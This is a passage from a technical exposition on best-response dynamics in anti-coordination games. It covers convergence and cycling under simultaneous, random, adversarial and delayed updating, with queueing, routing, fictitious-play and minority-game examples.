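Simultaneous play almost never ends at an equilibrium if the agents have identical payoffs, choose their first actions at random and have many neighbours. Chellig, Durbac and Fountoulakis (2022) prove this in *Best response dynamics on random graphs* for networks in which every pair of agents is linked with the same probability. If the average number of neighbours is at least a large enough multiple of √n, where n is the number of agents, then with high probability all agents are playing the same action within four rounds. From then on, every agent switches in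 every round.

For example, suppose agents start by choosing at random between a slow server and one twice as fast. The fast server is the better choice for an agent when more than about a third of its neighbours are on the slow one. At the start about half are, well above that threshold, so everyone moves to the fast server. In the next round, everyone finds all their neighbours on the fast server and moves to the slow one. Chellig and colleagues show that when one option is better in this way, a single round is enough for all agents to end up on the same option, and the average number of neighbours need only exceed a constant times log n.

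When the options are equally good, the process needs a chance imbalance to start. One action is slightly more common at first, so slightly more than half of the agents see it as the more common one among their neighbours and choose the other. The imbalance then grows from round to round. Chellig and colleagues prove this case by comparing it with majority play, where the same growth leads the group to a lasting consensus. The two processes treat ties differently, but this affects too few agents to change the outcome.

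In sparser networks, some agents stay out of the cycle. Chellig and colleagues find that when one option is better, the typical exception is a small structure called a blocking star. In the server example, it consists of an agent on the fast server, a neighbour on the slow server who has no other links, and at most two further neighbours of the first agent. The first agent earns 2 from the neighbour on the slow server alone and could earn at most 2 by moving, so it stays, since indifferent agents in this model keep their current action. The neighbour on the slow server has no reason to move either, so both keep their servers whatever the rest of the network does.

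These stars disappear from the largest connected part of the network once the average number of neighbours exceeds about half the natural logarithm of n, plus a smaller term. For 10,000 agents and the server payoffs, the formula gives a threshold of roughly eight neighbours, although the theorem is about the limit of very large networks. Below this threshold, almost everyone may still switch together. As long as the average number of neighbours grows with n, however slowly, any fixed share of the population below 100% switches together within a number of rounds proportional to log n.

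A population can still cycle when its agents have different thresholds and so don't all switch together. In the simulations of Qiu and colleagues, an agent with d neighbours is equally likely to have any threshold from 1 to d. If 90% of the agents start on 0, an agent has, on average, a 90% chance of having enough neighbours on 0 to meet its threshold, so about 90% choose 1. That leaves about 10% on 0, so in the next round only about 10% choose 1, and the population is back near its starting split.

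If every agent had very many neighbours, this swing would last. The 10% of agents with the lowest thresholds would always play 1, the 10% with the highest would always play 0, and the remaining 80% would switch every round. On the sparser simulated networks, random differences between neighbourhoods could weaken the swing over time. But four of the five starting splits that Qiu and colleagues used were uneven, with 10%, 30%, 70% or 90% of agents playing 0, so many of their runs probably ended in two-step cycles.

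### What the proofs assume

Both proofs need more than simultaneous updating and a wish to differ. They also rely on the following conditions.

- **Influence is symmetric.** If one agent's action counts for another, the reverse holds with the same weight. Adam and colleagues allow different weights on different edges, and even allow some pairs to want to match, as long as both members of the pair want the same thing. In matching pennies they want opposite things, and simultaneous play runs through all four states before it repeats. One-sided influence can also lengthen cycles when every agent wants to differ. If three agents in a ring each avoid only the next one's action, play from (0,0,1) takes six rounds to return. Three separate rings of this kind, with three, five and seven agents, can together take 210 rounds.
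- **Thresholds stay fixed.** The potential uses each agent's threshold to measure progress, so a threshold that moves can undo it. An agent whose threshold alternated between 0 and a number larger than its neighbourhood could follow any pattern at all. Agents whose thresholds are permanently at one of these extremes cause no trouble, since they change action at most once.
- **A deterministic rule settles ties.** Any of the fixed rules that work for agents who move alone will do here too. If indifferent agents tossed coins instead, the same state could lead to different next states, and the two-step pattern would no longer be guaranteed. Coin tosses would not rescue the square from its cycle, however, because no agent is indifferent at (0,0,0,0) or (1,1,1,1).
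- **Agents respond only to the last round.** In the doubled graph, this is why every edge runs between the even and odd layers. If agents also looked at their neighbours' actions two rounds back, edges would join copies within a layer. Neighbouring copies would then move at the same moment, and their moves could cancel again.
- **The agents are finite in number and have two actions each.** Some infinite networks break the two-step rule even if no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. *Percolation in majority dynamics* (2019) notes this for majority play, and cites proofs by Moran and by Ginosar and Holzman that each agent still ends up with a period of at most two if the network does not spread out too fast.

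## What happens when only some agents move at once, or act on old information

The proofs for sequential and simultaneous play cover the two extremes of timing. When only some agents revise in a step, the outcome depends a good deal on whether those agents are neighbours. For example, suppose all four agents in the square with threshold 1 start on 1. If agents 1 and 3 revise together, each sees two neighbours on 1 and switches to 0. They don't share an edge, so neither switch changes the other agent's best response, and play reaches the equilibrium (0,1,0,1) in one step.

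Now let the neighbours 1 and 2 revise together, then the neighbours 3 and 4, and so on in turn. There are still two agents per step, but play never settles:

(1,1,1,1) → (0,0,1,1) → (0,0,1,1) → (1,1,1,1) → (1,1,0,0) → (1,1,0,0) → (1,1,1,1)

This cycle takes six steps, so the two-step limit for simultaneous play does not hold when only some agents move at once. But if neighbours never revise in the same step, the potential falls with every switch, and play settles as it does when agents move one at a time.

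### Agents that sit out some rounds at random

Inertia, a tendency to keep the current action, can separate agents who are in phase. Suppose two agents both play A, and each independently revises with probability p in each round. They separate if exactly one revises, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

| p | Chance of separating in a round | Average wait in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
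| 0.3 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0 | endless |

Once the two agents choose different actions, neither moves again. The average wait until then is the same whether each agent's chance of switching in a round is 0.1 or 0.9, though both usually stay put at 0.1 and both usually switch at 0.9.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) calls this rule the best-response dynamic with inertia. It cites Peyton Young's 2004 result that this dynamic reaches an equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every state, some sequence of best-response moves by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. Every game with a potential meets this condition.

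Young's result holds because random participation sometimes imitates sequential play by accident. With n agents, the chance that one particular agent revises while all the others sit out is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is above zero whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that at most L single moves are needed to reach an equilibrium from any state. The chance that the next L rounds happen to contain exactly those moves is then at least

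q = [p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]ᴸ.

If play doesn't reach an equilibrium within L rounds, it has a probability of at least q of reaching one in the next L rounds, whatever state it is in. The probability of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once agents with thresholds reach an equilibrium, they stay there.

The number q is usually far too pessimistic, because simultaneous moves can also help. In the square, two single moves lead from (0,0,0,0) to an equilibrium. With p = ½, the chance that those two moves happen in the next two rounds is only 1 in 256. But play also reaches an equilibrium if agents 1 and 3 revise together while 2 and 4 sit out, or the other way round, and the chance of this is 1 in 8 in a single round. Over all possible transitions, play takes 3.9 rounds on average to settle.

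Random participation does not help in matching pennies, which has no equilibrium to reach. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) describes weakly acyclic games as the largest class in which a closely related rule is guaranteed to converge. Johnston and colleagues prove that, among games without indifference that have an equilibrium, all but an exponentially small fraction are weakly acyclic when there are many players relative to the number of actions, while games with a potential are very rare. The known exceptions contain a loop of states where only one player wants to move at a time. That player can only wait or take the next step around the loop, so random timing never leads play out of it.

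### How long a crowd can keep swinging

Play that settles with probability 1 can still take extremely long to do so, and Johnston and colleagues say they do not address convergence time. Suppose 1,000 agents are all neighbours of one another and each prefers the action that fewer of the others play. Play can stop only when exactly 500 agents are on each action. Everyone starts on 0 and revises with probability 0.3.

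The group soon swings between about 412 and 588 agents on action 1. When 588 agents are on action 1, all of them would rather switch, and 30% of them (about 176) do. That leaves 412 on action 1 and 588 on action 0, and about 176 agents then switch back. These numbers vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about 16 agents, but an exact split is 88 agents away. The group will eventually reach one, but this would typically take many millions of rounds.

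With p = 0.01, the same group settles quickly. Half the agents leave action 0 within about 70 rounds. By then only about five switch per round, so the group soon reaches an exact 500–500 split. A value of p that works well for two agents can therefore be much too high for a thousand, and a dense group needs more inertia than a sparse one.

### The worst possible schedule

Random timing is a fairly kind assumption, since nobody is choosing the moments at which agents revise. Jaggard and colleagues look at the opposite case, in which the schedule may be as unhelpful as possible so long as every agent gets infinitely many turns. Their main theorem rests on these conditions:

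- There are finitely many agents, each with finitely many actions and a deterministic rule for choosing among them.
- Each agent's rule ignores its own past and present actions.
- Each rule has bounded recall, so it depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds. It may also depend on the time.
- Every agent sees a new action as soon as another agent takes it.
- There are at least two limit states, meaning states where play comes to rest for good from some start under some fair schedule.

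Under these conditions, there is always a starting history and a fair schedule for which play never settles. For best responders who are never indifferent, the limit states are the equilibria, so two equilibria are enough for this to happen.

This conclusion is easy to prove for the threshold games in the earlier sections. If every threshold lies between 1 and the agent's number of neighbours, simultaneous play that starts with everyone on 0 cycles forever, as it does in the square. Simultaneous play is a fair schedule, so every such game has at least one fair schedule under which play never settles.

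The theorem also covers more sophisticated rules, such as responding to what neighbours did on average over the last ten rounds, or following one rule in odd rounds and another in even ones. Under these rules too, if the group has two states where it could settle, some schedule keeps it from ever settling. The result applies outside anti-coordination games as well. The networks that make up the Internet choose routes with the Border Gateway Protocol, which amounts to repeated best response. Jaggard and colleagues recover an earlier result by Sami and colleagues that routing can oscillate forever if more than one stable set of routes exists.

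### How the proof keeps play undecided

The proof uses the idea of a committed history, from which every fair schedule leads to the same final state. In the two-agent game, the states A,B and B,A are committed, but A,A and B,B are not, because the final state depends on which agent moves first.

Jaggard and colleagues first treat each block of k rounds as one big round, which reduces any bounded-recall rule to one that depends only on the previous step. They then compare two committed histories of equal length whose latest states differ in just one agent's action. If that agent revises first, it makes the same choice in both cases because it ignores its own action, and the two runs are identical from then on. Both histories must therefore lead to the same final state.

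This implies that some start is uncommitted. Changing one agent's action at a time can turn any start into any other. If every start were committed, the final state would stay the same after each change, so there would be only one limit state, but the theorem assumes at least two.

The proof must still show that every agent can keep getting turns without settling the outcome. Jaggard and colleagues show that, from any uncommitted history, the schedule can let any given agent revise at some point and still leave play uncommitted. If it could not, every possible turn for that agent would commit play. Comparing these cases one agent at a time, as before, shows that they would all lead to the same final state, so play would already have been committed at the start, which contradicts the assumption. The schedule can therefore rotate through the agents forever without committing play. Best responders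 never reach an equilibrium under this schedule, because reaching one would commit them to it.

From A,A in the two-agent game, giving only one agent a turn would commit play to an equilibrium. Giving both a turn leads to B,B, which is still uncommitted, and repeating this produces the familiar cycle. The method comes from Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's proof that no protocol can guarantee agreement among computers with unpredictable delays if even one computer may fail. In this game no agent fails, and play cycles only because the agents' rules are so simple.

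### Limits on waiting, and the difficulty of checking

A natural response is to limit how long any agent can go without a turn. Jaggard, Schapira and Wright (2011), in *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics*, study schedules in which every agent revises at least once in any r consecutive steps. This limit does not help agents who are in phase, because simultaneous play gives everyone a turn in every step and so satisfies it for every r. Those agents need a limit on how often neighbours revise at the same time.

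In some other games, limiting how long agents wait between turns does determine whether play is certain to settle. In one example from the 2011 paper, each of n agents plays x if all the others play x, and otherwise plays y. The two equilibria are everyone on x and everyone on y. Suppose a single agent is on y, and at each step the schedule lets only the agent on y and the next one revise. The agent on y sees everyone else on x and returns to x, while the next agent sees one y and switches to it. The single y can move round the group forever this way, and each agent gets a turn in every n − 1 steps. If agents must get turns more often than that, the schedule has to let other agents revise too, which puts two or more agents on y. Play then reaches the equilibrium where everyone plays y.

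The same paper proves that some n-agent systems with two actions always settle if no agent waits longer than a certain number of steps, but can keep changing forever if agents may wait one step more. This limit grows exponentially with n, so testing a system with moderate delays cannot prove that it will settle with longer ones.

Analysing the rules directly is no easier in general. Jaggard and colleagues show that if each agent knows only its own rule, checking whether a system always settles can require the agents to exchange on the order of 2ⁿ bits. If all the rules are given in compact form, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time.

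### Messages that arrive late

The theorem assumes that agents see each other's actions immediately. *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync* (Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, 2013) drops this assumption. In its model, an agent that changes its action sends a message to every other agent. Messages between any two agents arrive in order but can take arbitrarily long. Whenever an agent receives a message, it best-responds to the last action each of the others reported to it.

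For games with two actions and no indifference, they find that the games that settle under any such timing are exactly the dominance-solvable ones. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly removing actions that are never a best response to the remaining actions leaves each agent with one action.

A line of three agents can pass the test. Suppose agent 1 always plays 1. Agent 2 plays 1 only if both its neighbours play 0, so it ends up on 0. Agent 3's only neighbour is agent 2, and its best response is to play the opposite action, so it ends up on 1. If messages arrive late, the agents may take longer to settle, but they end up on the same actions.

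Most anti-coordination games fail the elimination test at the first step. If an agent's threshold lies between 1 and its number of neighbours, its best response is 1 when all its neighbours play 0, and 0 when they all play 1, so neither action can be eliminated. When all agents are like this, the elimination cannot start, and some pattern of delays keeps agents switching actions forever.

In the proof, play reaches an equilibrium and then leaves it, because messages sent earlier are still in transit and agents who receive them at the wrong moment respond to actions that others have abandoned. So even if every agent is playing a best response to the actual state, an observer can't conclude that play has settled until the old messages have arrived.

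With more than two actions, it can be impossible to check whether play always settles despite delays. Engelberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide this for every game with 11 agents. They use the queue of undelivered messages, which can grow without limit, as the memory of a computer that the agents' best responses operate. Deciding whether play always settles then amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program always stops. For two actions on a graph, the elimination test is fast.

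### Why "can fail" and "almost surely settles" are both true

The worst-case theorem requires only that a bad schedule exists, while the result about random participation concerns how likely such a schedule is. In the two-agent game with p = 0.3, the agents stay matched for a round if both revise or both sit out, which has probability 0.58. Any finite stretch of a bad schedule can still occur, but the chance of staying matched for 20 rounds in a row is about 1 in 50,000, and the chance of staying matched forever is zero.

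Random participation also violates a condition of the theorem if we treat it as part of the agent's own rule. An agent that sits out a round repeats its current action, so its next action depends on its current one.

Which result is the better guide depends on what determines when agents revise. If they revise at independent random moments, the worst case is not a serious concern for a small group. But if every collision restarts a fixed retry timer for both agents, they wait equally long and collide again, so the bad schedule arises without an adversary. Delays that look irregular may have the same effect if a shared cause, such as a busy server, holds up all the agents equally.

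### Reading now and acting later

Two agents can keep choosing the same action even without a shared clock if each takes time to decide. Suppose both are on A. One reads the state, and before it acts, the other reads the same state. Both then switch to B at different moments and match again. The second agent to switch acted on stale information, because the first had already moved to B.

Suppose one agent acts a time d after reading, and the other agent starts revisions at random moments, at an average rate r. The chance that the other agent starts at least one revision in that time is 1 − exp(−rd).

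| rd | Chance of a revision starting within the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |

The chance depends on the product rd, so slow thinking does no harm if agents revise rarely enough. The numbers are illustrative and leave out revisions that the other agent had already begun when the first one read the state. Including these raises the chance at rd = 0.1 from about 10% to 18%, if they take equally long. Having more neighbours also raises the chance. With ten independent neighbours, each with rd = 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one starts a revision within the gap. A language-model agent that reasons for minutes before each move can easily have a large d.

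For two agents, each overlap acts like one round of simultaneous play, and eventually one agent revises without overlapping the other. Large groups behave more like the thousand agents above, where so many respond to the same information that differences in timing average out.

### Queues and roads

Computer scientists have studied this problem for decades in systems that send jobs to servers. Dahlin (1998) describes a "herd effect", in which everyone keeps sending requests to machines that seem idle until new load information arrives, quickly overloading them. *PSP* (2026) reports herding and persistent oscillations in data-centre networks that send traffic to the shortest queue, even though their information may be only microseconds old.

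In *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000), Mitzenmacher simulated the effect of old information on a system of 100 servers running at 90% of capacity. In one set of simulations, most jobs joined the shorter of two randomly chosen queues, and the rest joined the shortest queue of all. Both choices were based on queue lengths from a fixed time earlier. The table gives the average time a job spent waiting and being served. Times and the age of the information are in units of the average service time.

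| Age of information | Share going to the shortest queue | Their average time | Average time of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.20 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 25% | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 1% | 4.67 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 1% | 6.89 | 6.81 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 |

Going to the shortest queue helps when the information is fairly fresh. When the information is five service times old, doing so helps if only a few jobs try it but not if a quarter do, because they all pick the same few servers. When the information is ten service times old, jobs in the larger group take 10.94 service times on average, longer than the 10 that standard queueing theory gives for jobs that ignore the information and choose a server at random. If every job picks the better of two random servers, the average is 6.74.

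Mitzenmacher also varied the age of the information from job to job. When ages followed an exponential distribution, all the strategies that used load information did much better than with a fixed age equal to the mean. The random ages broke the symmetry between jobs that arrived at nearly the same time, because those jobs now had different information about the queues, some of it very recent.

Revising at random times is not enough to prevent oscillation, however, if everyone relies on the same outdated information. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (2005) models drivers who reconsider their route at random times, using a bulletin board of travel times that is refreshed at regular intervals. The model assumes so many drivers that it treats traffic as a fluid. If drivers always switch to the route the board lists as faster, traffic oscillates no matter how often the board is refreshed.

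The thousand-agent example shows why. Suppose there are two equal routes, and each driver reconsiders once an hour on average. If traffic information is updated hourly, 63% of the drivers on the busier route reconsider before the next update, and all of them switch. Traffic ends up alternating between a 73–27 split and its reverse. If the information is updated every six minutes, only about 10% reconsider between updates, and the swing shrinks to about 52–48. More frequent updates shrink it further but never eliminate it, because the model treats traffic as a fluid, without the chance variation that could bring it to an exact balance.

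Several remedies work by reducing the number of agents who respond to the same information. One is to have each agent choose between two random servers. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) proposes another for cases where customers need time to travel to a queue. Its policy spreads customers roughly in proportion to each station's capacity and sends only a small extra share to the shortest queue. The paper mentions hospitals, where announced waiting times can make the load swing between emergency departments.

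A system can also correct old information between updates. Mitzenmacher describes TranSend, a network service whose designers saw rapid oscillations in queue lengths because it updated load information only periodically. The remedy was essentially to add each new job to the listed queue as soon as the job chose a server, so that the list included choices the servers had not yet reported. In Mitzenmacher's simulations with 100 servers and infrequent updates, this did better than choosing between two random servers, but it requires a central record that every job can change.

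## How own actions, longer memory and more options change the result

The proofs for sequential and simultaneous play assume that agents respond only to their neighbours, remember one round, choose between two actions and influence each other equally. Some changes to these assumptions hurt sequential play more than simultaneous play, and others allow simultaneous play to run through very long cycles.

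### Agents that count their own last action

Qiu and colleagues also study agents that count their own last action among the actions to avoid. They give the example of drivers changing lanes, whose next lane depends on their current lane and the cars nearby. An agent of this kind plays 1 if at least t of the actions it counts, including its own, are 0. An equilibrium is now a state in which no agent changes its action under this rule.

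An agent that counts its own action along with its neighbours' actions can switch at every turn, even if its neighbours never change theirs. Suppose exactly t − 1 of its neighbours play 0. If the agent also plays 0, it counts t zeros and switches to 1. It then counts only t − 1 zeros and switches back.

Three agents who are all neighbours and have threshold 2 have no equilibrium at all. Each counts the same three actions and picks the less common one, so all three always want the same action, and they can't stay on it together. Qiu and colleagues note that the same is true of any ring with an odd number of such agents. If the three agents start on 0 and revise together, they alternate between all 0 and all 1. If they revise in turn from (0,0,1), the state after each full pass is

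(0,0,1) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (0,1,1) → (0,0,1).

The sequential cycle is twice as long as the simultaneous one, and the gap can widen in larger networks. *On Some Special Classes of Sequential Dynamical Systems* (2003) constructs networks whose sequential cycles grow exponentially in length with the number of agents. These agents follow the NOR rule, so they play 1 only if every action they count is 0. When the same agents play simultaneously, they still end in an equilibrium or a two-step cycle.

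This is because an agent's own action acts like a neighbour that always moves when the agent does. An agent that switches still matches its own action, just as two matched neighbours who switch together still match, and sequential updating cannot prevent this. In the doubled graph, however, counting oneself just adds an edge between an agent's even copy and its odd copy. These copies revise at different times and influence each other equally, so the proof for simultaneous play still works. The n extra edges in each half of the count raise the limit only from 6m − 2n rounds to 6m + n.

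The doubled graph describes agents who all respond to the previous round, so it does not help with sequential play. An agent late in a sequential pass responds to its own action from the previous pass but to some of its neighbours' actions from the current one.

The sequential potential almost rules out long cycles. If we replace t with t − ½ in each agent's term, an agent with z neighbours on 0 changes the potential by 2(t − 1 − z) when it switches to 1, and by 2(z − t + 1) when it switches to 0. Neither change is positive, but both are zero when z = t − 1. Restless agents can therefore keep switching without lowering the potential, and their moves can make other agents restless. The long cycles consist entirely of moves by restless agents.

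Finding an equilibrium also becomes much harder. Qiu and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even on bipartite graphs. Their proof relies on agents with threshold 1, which cannot stay on 0 because their own 0 is enough to make them switch. Such an agent can stay on 1 only if at least one neighbour plays 0. A network of agents can combine these conditions to encode 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once.

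Some networks remain easy to check for equilibria. If all agents are neighbours of one another, they all count the same total, so agents with equal thresholds must choose the same action. With k different thresholds, at most k + 1 states can be equilibria. If all the thresholds are equal, there is no equilibrium unless the agents play a fixed action whatever the others do.

Equilibria were also rare in simulations where agents counted their own actions. Only 710 of the 20,000 small games that Qiu and colleagues checked had an equilibrium, and 706 of these had exactly one. In the other 19,290 games, simultaneous play must end in a two-step cycle and sequential play never settles. When agents ignored their own actions, all 20,000 games had an equilibrium.

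When agents took their own actions into account, simultaneous play on the large networks took slightly longer to reach its final pattern, at 7 to 17 rounds on average. The longest run took 53 rounds, compared with 24 when agents ignored their own actions. The difference was larger in denser networks, because the time rose almost linearly with the average number of neighbours.

An agent might instead favour its current action, for example because switching is costly. The general model of Adam and colleagues lets agents give their own last action any weight, positive or negative. Sequential play still converges with a switching cost, since the cost only rules out some of the improving moves. But under simultaneous play, a switching cost doesn't separate agents who are in phase. In the square with the simple payoff, each agent gains 2 by leaving (0,0,0,0). If switching costs less than 2, all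 four switch and the cycle continues, and if it costs more, all four stay on the same action. Random inertia works better because it holds back only some of the agents.

### Responding to average behaviour

An agent that remembers more of the past could notice that the other one keeps changing, which might help. The best-known rule that uses longer memory is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. Each agent best-responds to the mix of actions the other has played so far, as if the other drew its actions at random from a fixed mix.

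Suppose two agents start on A, earn 1 when they differ, and keep their current action in a tie.

| Round | Other agent's past actions (A, B) | Both play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | 1, 0 | B |
| 3 | 1, 1 | B |
| 4 | 1, 2 | A |
| 5 | 2, 2 | A |
| 6 | 3, 2 | B |
| 7 | 3, 3 | B |

The agents always have identical records, so they always make the same choice. Each option's share of past play approaches one half, as it would if both agents tossed coins, though coin tosses would lead them to choose differently from each other half the time. Their play now repeats every four rounds instead of every two.

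One objection to fictitious play is that an agent may earn less on average than it could guarantee itself. In this game, an agent can guarantee an average of ½ by tossing a coin, while fictitious play earns 0. Sela and Herreiner recount in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (1999) that Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps, and separately Peyton Young, raised this kind of objection in 1993.

According to Berger (2006), Koichi Miyazawa proved that beliefs in fictitious play converge in games with two players and two actions each. The example shows that the players' actions need not converge when their beliefs do. *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms* (2015) calls it weak learning when averages approach an equilibrium but the actions played in each round do not. The paper proposes that players gradually shift towards choosing at random, giving each action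 a probability equal to the share of past rounds in which they played it. If those shares stay at one half, the agents end up choosing each action with equal probability and differ half the time.

Random tie-breaking does better in the two-agent game. By round 3, each agent has seen as many As as Bs, so if each tosses a coin, they choose different actions with probability ½. If agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B, agent 1 has then seen more Bs and keeps playing A, while agent 2 has seen more As and keeps playing B. If the coins match, the agents are tied again two rounds later and toss again. Coin tosses did not help agents who responded only to the last round, because those agents were never indifferent while their actions matched.

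This remedy works only if exact ties can occur. If one option is √2 times as good as the other, exact ties never occur, and identical agents with identical records will always make the same choice as each other.

With two agents and two actions, renaming one agent's actions turns an anti-coordination game into a coordination game, so results about coordination games apply here too. Sela and Herreiner study pure coordination games, in which players earn nothing unless they match. They prove that players who remember every round almost surely coordinate with each other, while players who remember only a fixed number of rounds may not. Foster and Young (1996) show in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that rules like fictitious play can fail in some coordination games. Rules that eventually forget the past and include small random changes lead players to coordinate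 with probability 1 in the long run. The random changes are essential because forgetting alone doesn't make identical agents act differently.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes miscoordination as a general problem for fictitious play, particularly when players use the same algorithm and earn more by choosing different actions. It mentions tie-breaking rules and randomisation as partial remedies.

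Timing matters here as well. Players update in turn in Brown's original version and together in the modern one. If two agents have both played A once and then take turns, agent 1 switches to B. Agent 2 has now seen one A and one B, and however it breaks the tie, the agents soon choose different actions and keep doing so.

### Remembering a fixed number of rounds

Agents may instead respond to the last k rounds, giving each equal weight. Suppose k is odd, so that ties never occur, and two agents' records both start with k rounds of A. With k = 3, the agents settle into playing A for two rounds and then B for two rounds. With k = 9, they play each option for five rounds at a time. A longer memory makes them switch less often, but they still choose the same option as each other in every round.

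Two agents who always match behave like one unit responding to its own past, a system researchers have studied as a model of a nerve cell. Ebélé and Ndoundam (2015), in *Study of all the periods of a Neuronal Recurrence Equation*, cite a theorem by Cosnard and colleagues about such units. If the weights on the last k rounds read the same forwards and backwards, as equal weights do, the length of every cycle divides k + 1. For k = 1, this gives the familiar limit of two rounds per cycle.

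An extension of the doubled graph shows why, and also covers whole networks. If agents remember k rounds, each agent gets k + 1 copies, one in each of k + 1 layers. Each layer holds the actions from one of the last k + 1 rounds. In each new round, the copies in the oldest layer revise in response to the other layers, which hold the last k rounds. No edges run within a layer, so copies that revise together do not affect each other.

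The potential argument also needs the influence between copies to be mutual. If one copy sees another s rounds back, the second sees the first k + 1 − s rounds back when it moves. Actions from s and k + 1 − s rounds back must therefore carry equal weight, which is the condition in the theorem. If neighbours also influence each other equally, play on the layered graph settles, and the original agents repeat their actions every k + 1 rounds or sooner.

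Cosnard and colleagues also cover a form of fading memory. If a unit avoids its past actions and each round counts at most half as much as the next, cycles again have at most k + 1 steps.

Other weights allow much longer cycles. In one example from Ebélé and Ndoundam, a single unit remembers 30 rounds. A 1 played 11, 13, 22 or 26 rounds ago pushes the unit toward playing 1 again, while a 1 in any other remembered round pushes it strongly toward 0. Of the roughly 1.07 billion possible starting records, 4,094 lead to a cycle of 11 rounds, 24,573 lead to a cycle of 13, and the rest lead to playing 0 forever.

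A unit with 60 rounds of memory can imitate two of these units, one active in even rounds and the other in odd rounds. If one follows the 11-round cycle and the other the 13-round cycle, the combined sequence repeats every 2 × 11 × 13 = 286 rounds. *Period-halving Bifurcation of a Neuronal Recurrence Equation* (2011) describes an earlier construction in which the cycle length grows exponentially with memory length.

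Interacting units can have even longer cycles. *Réseaux d'Automates de Caianiello Revisité* gives a network of 2n + 2 units with memory k that has a cycle of k × 2ⁿᵏ rounds. For eight units that each remember two rounds, the cycle lasts 128 rounds. The 30-round example mixes attraction and avoidance, so it does not describe a pure anti-coordination agent, but it shows that the limit of k + 1 depends on the weights as well as the length of the memory.

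### When agents use different memory rules

Agents with different rules can choose different actions even if they see the same history. The economist Brian Arthur explored this with the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide each week whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too crowded. They know only past attendance, and each person has several ways of predicting attendance for the coming week. If everyone predicts a crowded bar, nobody goes, and the prediction is wrong.

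Moro's *The Minority Game* reviews a simpler version by Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang. An odd number of agents, N, repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Everyone sees which side won each of the last m rounds. Each agent has a few strategies, each a table that gives a choice for every possible record of m winners. After each round, the agent gives a point to every strategy that would have picked the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. It then uses the strategy with the most points.

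Attendance on each side keeps fluctuating around one half. Moro measures the fluctuations by the variance of the difference between the two sides, divided by the number of agents, N. This ratio equals 1 if agents choose at random. For a fixed number of strategies per agent, the ratio in simulations depends only on 2ᵐ/N, the number of possible records divided by the number of agents.

- When 2ᵐ/N is small, the fluctuations are far larger than under random choice, and the losing side is often much bigger than half the group.
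- Near 2ᵐ/N = ½, they reach a minimum below the random level. For 301 agents, this corresponds to a memory of about seven rounds.
- When 2ᵐ/N is large, they approach the random level.

Short memories leave too few different strategies, so many agents use the same one at the same time and make the same choice. With m = 2, there are four possible records and only 16 possible strategies. If 301 agents each hold two strategies, there are about 38 copies of each on average. Moro's simulations show periodic patterns in attendance at m = 2 and m = 7, but not at m = 15.

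The one-round game has equilibria in the sense used here, although Moro says that the agents are searching for a "non-existing equilibrium". If the two sides differ by one agent, an agent who switches from the larger side makes the other side larger and gains nothing. The agents keep moving because their strategies respond to a changing record and the strategies' scores keep changing. Different rules reduce the crowding, but play still doesn't settle.

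### More than two actions

With more than two options, two agents that chose the same one have several best responses, so they can separate by picking different ones. Suppose there are k options and each agent switches at random to one of the other k − 1. They match again with probability 1/(k − 1), so they separate with probability (k − 2)/(k − 1). This is 0% for two options, 50% for three and about 89% for ten.

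Once two agents have chosen different actions, they stay apart only if each keeps its action while it is still a best response. If they have three options and pick at random among their best responses every round, they have a ¼ chance of colliding again in the next round.

Extra options don't help if the agents choose among them in the same way. Suppose both agents use the same list of options, and each takes the first one that the other did not just use. If both start at A, they both move to B and then back to A, however long the list is. If each instead takes the option listed after the one the other just used, they go through all k options together and repeat after k rounds.

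The two-step limit therefore holds under some tie-breaking rules but not others. It holds on any graph with mutual influence if agents choose the option that the fewest neighbours used and break ties by taking the first such option on a fixed list. In the doubled graph, each move then either reduces the number of conflicts or leads to an earlier option on the list without adding conflicts. The limit does not hold under the rule of always moving on, because a copy may leave an action that was still a best response.

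Poljak and Sůra (1983), in *On periodical behaviour in societies with symmetric influences*, proved the two-step limit for any finite number of opinions when members of a society adopt the majority opinion around them. With two options, swapping their names in every second round turns majority play into anti-coordination. This does not work with three or more options, because avoiding one no longer determines which other option to choose.

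### Random games with many actions

Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, study games with less structure. Each combination of actions gets a random score, which every player earns. They prove that when two players have enough actions, simultaneous play almost always ends in a two-step cycle, with at least a 99% chance of reaching it within 16 rounds.

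The proof resembles the account of two equilibria out of step on the square. Simultaneous play between two players splits into two games in which the players take turns. In one, player 1 responds in round 1 to player 2's starting action, player 2 responds to that in round 2, and so on. In the other, player 2 goes first, responding in round 1 to player 1's starting action. The score rises whenever a player changes action, so each turn-taking game ends at an equilibrium. If the two games end at different equilibria, the actual players alternate between two mismatched pairs of actions, with one action from each equilibrium in every pair.

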